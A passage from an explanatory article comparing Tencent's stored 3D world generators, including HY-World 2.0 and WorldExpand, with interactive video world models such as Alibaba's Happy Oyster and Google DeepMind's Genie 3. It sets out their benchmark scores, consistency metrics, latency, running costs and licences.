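| WorldExpand | Four panoramas at once | Views can agree from the start | Only four new positions |

NVIDIA's Lyra 2.0, from April 2026, generates a long walkthrough video and reconstructs the scene from it. If the camera moves 10 metres at 1.5 metres a second, a video at 24 frames a second has 160 frames about 6 centimetres apart. HY-World 2.0 could cover the same distance with 21 keyframes half a metre apart. Lyra's closer spacing makes it easier to match surfaces between frames.

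A walkthrough has an advantage in generating large places because it can go through a door, generate the next room and continue from there. HY-World 2.0 plans all its routes on the ground visible in the first panorama. However, each new part of a walkthrough depends on earlier generated frames, so a mistake in the first room can affect every room after it. HY-World 2.0's routes all start from the same panorama, which limits how far such errors can build up, but separate routes are hard to keep consistent where they meet.

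WorldExpand, which Tencent researchers and university colleagues presented in November 2026, addresses this by generating four panoramas together. Before choosing their positions, the software divides the scene into four quarters and turns the dividing lines towards the nearest walls. It does this by finding the angle θ that minimises

d(θ) + d(θ + 90°) + d(θ + 180°) + d(θ + 270°)

where d is the distance to the edge of the scene in each direction. In a square room, the lines then meet the walls at right angles and the open corners fall inside the quarters, so each new panorama has space to explore.

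When Yin and colleagues trained a version that generated the panoramas separately instead of together, PSNR fell from 20.16 to 18.27 decibels, and overlapping parts of the scene no longer matched.

The HY-World 2.0 paper also compares WorldExpand with Matrix-3D on 64 test cases from each of two datasets. For the F1 score, a point counts as correct if it lies within 5 centimetres of the true surface.

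| Test scenes | System | PSNR | F1 at 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreal Engine | Matrix-3D | 17.30 | 20.32 |
| Unreal Engine | WorldExpand | 20.16 | 29.02 |
| RealSee3D | Matrix-3D | 17.44 | 35.04 |
| RealSee3D | WorldExpand | 18.06 | 41.44 |

The lead is smaller on RealSee3D, which neither system used for training. The comparison also favors WorldExpand, because Matrix-3D had to make four separate videos with 324 frames in total, but the test used only the frames at WorldExpand's four chosen positions. The remaining frames might have helped Matrix-3D's reconstruction.

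WorldExpand is faster than Matrix-3D but not faster than HY-World 2.0. Denoising its four panoramas took about 45 minutes, while WorldStereo 2.0 generated all its keyframes in less than five. The hardware may differ, but much of the gap probably comes from WorldStereo 2.0's distillation, which might also work for WorldExpand.

WorldExpand builds the final 3D scene with HY-World 2.0's last stage. It cuts every panorama into 21 flat views, estimates their depth with WorldMirror 2.0 and fits the splats. But it uses a single scale for the whole scene, whereas HY-World 2.0 fits a scale and a shift for each keyframe. Using a single scale preserves the relative depths that WorldMirror 2.0 predicted for the different views.

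The reuse shows that Tencent's reconstruction stage works with images from another generator. It is weaker evidence of adoption by other researchers, because nine of the paper's eleven authors are affiliated with Tencent. Amap and Valerant's developers provide better evidence of outside use, since both ran HY-World 2.0 to compare it with their own systems.

### Making the comparison fairer

Tencent, Amap and the developers of Valerant each tested their own system against rivals, using inputs, views and measures they chose themselves. WorldAct's developers, who had no world generator of their own to promote, tested it on scenes from Marble and HY-World 2.0. But their small test measures how easily WorldAct can take a world apart, not how good the world looks or how accurate its geometry is.

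A fairer comparison would give every system the same photographs and count every result, including failures. Someone outside the competing teams would choose the camera positions before seeing the worlds. Some of those positions should be far from the generated routes, where missing surfaces and floaters (stray fragments hanging in space) are easiest to see. WorldScore, the benchmark on which Tencent tested Voyager, could be a starting point.

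For a user vote, the number of scenes matters most. With one independent vote per scene, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of votes for one system and n is the number of scenes. If the vote is close to even, 100 scenes give a margin of about 10 percentage points, so a result of 55 to 45 would leave the winner uncertain. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take almost 400 scenes. At 712 seconds each, HY-World 2.0 would need just over three days to generate them on Tencent's hardware.

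## Alibaba's Happy Oyster and other models that generate video

Alibaba launched a world model called Happy Oyster on 16 April 2026, the same day Tencent released HY-World 2.0. Happy Oyster generates video as the user moves, while HY-World 2.0 builds a scene and stores it.

Happy Oyster comes from Alibaba Token Hub, one of Alibaba's business groups. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Launches HappyOyster, a World Model Product* describes two modes, which Alibaba first offered only through an early-access programme. In Wandering mode, a user describes a place or supplies a picture of it, then explores it for about a minute in first or third person. In Directing mode, the user watches a story and can use text, speech or images to switch the camera angle, direct a character or change the plot. A Directing session could last up to three minutes at 720p.

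### Live video, not a 3D file

CnTechPost's *Alibaba launches Happy Oyster world model for real-time 3D creation* presents Happy Oyster and HY-World 2.0 as rival 3D generators. The confusion is understandable, because video of a courtyard looks three-dimensional when near objects shift more than far ones. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds* likewise uses "3D worlds" in its headline, but it explains that the model generates one frame at a time, drawing on up to a minute of earlier output.

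Happy Oyster's users also get video. The model is available through fal, a company that hosts AI models for developers. A program that creates a world there gets back an ID, a status, a title, the mode and the address of the first picture, but no mesh, point cloud or splat file, according to fal's *Happy Oyster*. The world itself arrives as live video over WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in a browser, according to fal's documentation. Happy Oyster might still use some 3D representation internally, but users don't receive a 3D file they could open in Unity.

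Alibaba has disclosed little about the method. Alibaba Cloud says the company trained the model on long videos so that it would learn how scenes change, and that a single model handles text, images and movement commands. It also generates sound along with the picture.

### Access since the launch

Alibaba released version 1.0 on 17 June and renamed Wandering mode "Adventure", according to 新智元's *阿里又放大招！一句话，造一个能走进去的世界* (2026). On 19 July Alibaba began a limited test for businesses and developers on Bailian, its cloud platform for AI models. IT之家's *阿里“快乐生蚝”上线，一句话生成可玩世界* (2026) reports that Adventure sessions can now last more than a minute and that users can save a session as a video. In Directing mode, they can also pause the story, go back and rewrite it.

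People outside that test can use the model through fal, which takes between 30 seconds and two minutes to prepare a world. In July, fal listed the price as $0 per second of computing. This is probably an introductory offer or an empty field, since GPUs cost money to run. Alibaba has not released the weights, and *LongWM-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still listed the model as closed-source in November.

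### Genie 3 and the first tests

Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 in August 2025 and at first let only a small group of academics and creators use it. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) lists its limits at the time: users could start a world only from text, AI agents inside it could do little except move around, and it could not reproduce real places accurately. Google opened Genie 3 to American subscribers to its AI Ultra plan on 29 January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026). Wang and colleagues' November tests still used Genie 3.

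Three benchmarks compare it with Happy Oyster. *WBench* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes from Fudan University and the Chinese company Meituan. *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from Alibaba's Amap, and LongWM-Bench has co-authors from Alibaba Token Hub itself, so those two teams had an interest in the result.

The navigation scores in the table below are from Ying and colleagues, and the others are first-person scores from Xu and colleagues. All scores are out of 100. Most of the mechanics tests check whether the camera passes through solid objects. Matrix-Game 3.0 is an open model from the Chinese company Skywork.

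| | Genie 3 | Happy Oyster | HY-World 1.5 | Matrix-Game 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 73.3 | 85.1 | 87.5 | 83.5 |
| Commands followed exactly | 62.0 | 85.9 | 83.2 | 88.8 |
| Mechanics | 61.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Memory of places | 72.1 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 55.8 |

Genie 3 got more key presses wrong than the others but was the best at keeping walls solid. The two open models followed the keys well but failed every first-person mechanics test. Happy Oyster was in between, with good control and some ability to keep objects solid.

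In third person, where the user steers a visible character, Happy Oyster had the highest overall score, 70.7 against 61.9 for Genie 3. Xu and colleagues calculated these scores by multiplying each model's average by the share of tests in which their software could follow the character throughout, which was 96 per cent for Happy Oyster and 84 per cent for Genie 3. Before this step, Genie 3 was slightly ahead, with 73.8 against 73.3. Happy Oyster is therefore better at keeping a character intact and on screen, but the two are otherwise about equal.

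### Tencent's table: play time and consistency

The *HY-World 2.0* model card contains a table in which Tencent compares its stored worlds with video models. The stored world wins every row.

Tencent gives the play time of video models as "typically 1 min" and that of its own model as unlimited, because its model stores the scene. But the figure for video is already too low. Happy Oyster's Directing mode runs for three minutes, and Wang and colleagues gave 11 of their 12 models tasks lasting from one to three minutes. The exception was Genie 3, which Google's website limited to 60 seconds. A stored world is limited in space instead. A visitor can stay as long as they like but can't explore beyond the area the splats cover, while a video model can keep generating new areas.

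On 3D consistency, Tencent's flat "No" for video models is too strong, as explained in the first section, but they do forget. To measure this, Xu and colleagues sent the camera out and back, then reconstructed a point cloud from each half of the video. Even two scans of an unchanged room never match point for point, so they first split the outbound cloud into two random halves and measured the average distance σ from a point in one half to the nearest point in the other. They then measured the average distance δ from an outbound point to the nearest point on the return. The score is

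s = min(1, σ / δ)

If σ is 2 centimetres and δ is 4 centimetres, the score is 0.5. A sofa that disappeared while the camera was away would increase δ, but a new piano would not, because every outbound point would still have a match in the return cloud. Xu and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation from the return cloud to the outbound one and combine the two scores with the harmonic mean. For scores of 0.5 and 0.8, the result is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.62.

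Multiplied by 100, the scores for first-person videos of different lengths were:

| Model | Up to 15 seconds | 15 to 30 seconds | 30 to 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 80.1 | 72.2 | 61.8 |
| Lyra 2.0 | 73.7 | 69.5 | 53.9 |
| Happy Oyster | 67.1 | 62.7 | 41.3 |
| HY-World 1.5 | 77.2 | 67.6 | 38.1 |

Happy Oyster's score fell by more than a third between the shortest and longest videos, and HY-World 1.5's fell by half, though its videos normally last only about 30 seconds. But about a fifth of all first-person tests got the maximum score, meaning the two visits matched as closely as the method can measure.

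Memory scores can also be misleading, because a model that keeps the camera on one place is barely tested on whether it can show that place again after turning away. In LongWM-Bench, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 had the second-best score for keeping places the same over long periods, 79.3, compared with 62.8 for Happy Oyster. But Cosmos 3 turned the camera as instructed only 24 per cent of the time, while Happy Oyster did so 93 per cent of the time.

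Tencent has an advantage here because a stored scene has the same geometry on every visit. But any blur left by inconsistent keyframes also stays in the scene.

### Speed and control

Tencent's table lists "high latency" for video models in its row on real-time rendering. This is partly true, because many of them generate frames in batches. Matrix-Game 3.0 makes 40 frames at a time and plays 17 a second, so each batch lasts 2.4 seconds. If the model takes keyboard input only at the start of a batch, a key pressed just afterwards has no effect until the next batch. HY-World 1.5's batches last two thirds of a second. A graphics card drawing a stored scene at 60 frames a second can respond within about 17 milliseconds.

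Computing is becoming less of an obstacle. Skywork's Matrix-Game 3.5, from July 2026, produces 720p video at about 20 frames a second on one GPU, while Matrix-Game 3.0 produced 5.3 frames a second on a single H20 in Xu and colleagues' test. Different GPUs may account for part of the gap. Twenty frames a second is enough for live play, though a high frame rate doesn't guarantee a short delay.

The table omits the wait before play begins, which is shorter for video. HY-World 2.0 needs 712 seconds to build a world, and Happy Oyster needs at most about 120. A designer trying ten ideas one after another would wait almost two hours with HY-World 2.0 and at most about 20 minutes with Happy Oyster.

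The most overstated entry is "zero-error control", though it is true of the camera in a narrow sense. When a user moves through a stored scene, the software sets the camera's position directly, so a turn of 30 degrees is exactly 30 degrees. Video models have to produce pictures that look like such a turn, and they get some wrong. Happy Oyster followed 86 per cent of commands exactly. Its true rate may be a little higher, because Xu and colleagues had to estimate the camera's movement from the video, which introduces errors.

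*WMEval* (2026) compares video models with physical simulations, and its results suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the scene. The average direction of motion in Project Genie's video matched the simulation almost perfectly in a scene with dominoes (a cosine similarity of 0.99), but not in a scene with a rolling ball (−0.33, with wide variation between runs).

Even when the camera moves exactly as directed, the world can have other errors. If its scale is wrong or its collision mesh is faulty, a character may respond correctly to every command and still walk through a railing.

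Control also includes what a character can do. In Happy Oyster's Adventure mode, a player can sprint, jump and fight by pressing a single key for each, according to Heyn's *How To Create Games With AI*, a guide published by fal. With an exported HY-World 2.0 scene, a developer has to supply the character and its animations.

In the same row, Tencent says video models have "no real physics". That claim is fair for the open models, which almost never stopped at walls in the first-person tests. Genie 3 and Happy Oyster passed roughly half of those tests, which is far too unreliable for a game that depends on locked doors. In a stored scene, the "real physics collision" comes from the game engine and the mesh, and the "accurate lighting" is limited by the colours fixed in the splats.

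### Editing and engine support

Tencent describes video as "non-editable", which is true for a level designer, who can't select a car in a finished video and move it 10 centimetres to the left. But a Happy Oyster user can change the scene by typing an instruction while the model is generating the video. These edits are quick but imprecise, and the model may alter other things at the same time.

The row on engine support is mostly correct too. A game engine can play a video on a flat surface but can't let a character walk into it. A developer who needs geometry can run the video through a reconstruction model, such as Tencent's WorldMirror 2.0, though any inconsistency in the video will become a fault in the scene. Some products don't need an engine, and Alibaba's software kits for Android, iOS and the web let developers put the live video straight into an app.

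### What an hour of play costs

Tencent gives the rendering cost of a stored world as about zero. The section on running costs compared one build with HY-World 1.5, but newer video models are much cheaper to run. This example includes them and assumes that:

- Tencent used eight H20 GPUs for the 712-second build.
- Any GPU costs $2 an hour.
- One visitor plays for an hour, in several sessions where a model can't run that long.
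- The visitor's own computer draws the stored scene, using 300 watts at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The build then costs $3.16, and the visitor's electricity adds about 5 cents. For video, the GPU-hours needed for one hour of play are

playback frame rate ÷ frames generated per second on one GPU

HY-World 1.5 plays 24 frames a second and generated 1.30 on one H20 in Xu and colleagues' test, so an hour takes 18.5 GPU-hours.

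| Model | GPU-hours for one hour of play | Cost | Play time after which HY-World 2.0 is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| HY-World 1.5 | 18.5 | $36.92 | 5 minutes |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 3.2 | $6.37 | 30 minutes |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 1.0 | $2.00 | 1.6 hours |
| HY-World 2.0 | 1.6, for the build | $3.21 | – |

The five-minute figure for HY-World 1.5 is higher than the two minutes estimated in the section on running costs, mainly because Xu and colleagues ran the model at a lower resolution, with less than half as many pixels as 720p. The older models would also need several GPUs working together to keep up with live play, which wastes some of the GPUs' capacity and raises the cost.

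For a single visitor who plays for an hour, Matrix-Game 3.5 would be cheaper than building a world with HY-World 2.0. But the stored world would become cheaper after 24 minutes if Tencent used two GPUs for the build instead of eight, or after about 50 minutes if Matrix-Game 3.5 needs a GPU that costs $4 an hour.

The number of visitors matters much more. If a thousand people each spend an hour in the same courtyard, the studio still pays $3.16 for the stored version, plus the cost of sending out the file, compared with $2,000 for Matrix-Game 3.5. So Tencent's claim about cost is sound for a game level or a public exhibit, but weak for a world that one person visits once.

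### People, water, weather and events

Tencent's table also leaves out movement, which is the strongest argument for video models. A world from HY-World 2.0 is static. A developer can add rain, a flowing stream or a crowd in a game engine, but each one takes work. With a video model, the user can ask for them.

Genie 3 lets users change the world with a text instruction while they explore it. According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3*, DeepMind values these "promptable world events" because it uses such worlds to train AI agents, and events on demand give the agents more varied situations to deal with. For example, a robot that has to cross a street needs practice with cars that brake and pedestrians who step out.

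Heyn uses Happy Oyster for similar effects. One of the guide's prompts describes a San Francisco street with streetcars, cyclists and pedestrians who react to the players, and another describes an avalanche crossing a mountain road during a car race. Prompts like these show what people want from the model, but a selected clip can't show how often the model produces it.

In a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a vision-language model judged whether continuing processes, such as drifting, flowing and melting, developed sensibly or stayed unnaturally still. Happy Oyster scored 21.8 out of 100, Genie 3 scored 21.6, and the best model, DreamX-World, scored 35.7. The judge gave marks from 1 to 5, and one model's final score was exactly 0, so a mark of 1 probably counts as 0. Happy Oyster's average mark would then be about 1.9. Over a minute or more, water in a generated world often moves wrongly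 or stops.

Ying and colleagues tested whether models carried out requested events, such as a change in the weather or a new object appearing. Models that make ordinary short clips did much better than YUME 1.5, the only interactive world model in this part of the test. Alibaba's Wan 2.7 scored 84.0 out of 100 and the Chinese video generator Kling 3.0 scored 81.4, while YUME 1.5 scored 57.8. The researchers joined the clips from Wan and Kling by starting each one from the last frame of the one before. Happy Oyster and Genie 3, which people can walk around in, weren't included.

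Events also need to have lasting consequences. Heyn's prompt for a kart race includes a lap counter that reads "3/3". An ordinary game stores the lap number and increases it when the kart crosses the line, but in the generated race the counter is part of the picture, and the model has to predict how it should look in the next frame. The same applies to a broken window or an opened chest once the player has turned away. Heyn acknowledges that Happy Oyster lacks the fixed rules and persistent game state of a hand-built game.

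This makes video better suited to short experiences where surprise matters more than rules, such as an interactive film scene or a first test of a game idea. A designer could generate several video versions of a street, with traffic and rain, then use a frame from the best one to build a stored scene.

### Tencent makes both kinds

Tencent sums up its table by describing video as something you watch once, "then it's gone", but it has continued to develop video models. In October 2026, six months after HY-World 2.0, it released Hy-Nomas, an 8-billion-parameter model that generates 60-second videos, about twice as long as those of HY-World 1.5.

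Hy-Nomas is also easier to run than much of HY-World 2.0, and its licence is less restrictive. Its weights take up 16 GB at 16-bit precision, less than half the size of WorldStereo 2.0's, so they fit on a 24 GB gaming card with 8 GB left for processing the video. Tencent released it under Apache 2.0, so a studio in Berlin can build a product on it, which the licence for HY-World 2.0 probably doesn't allow.
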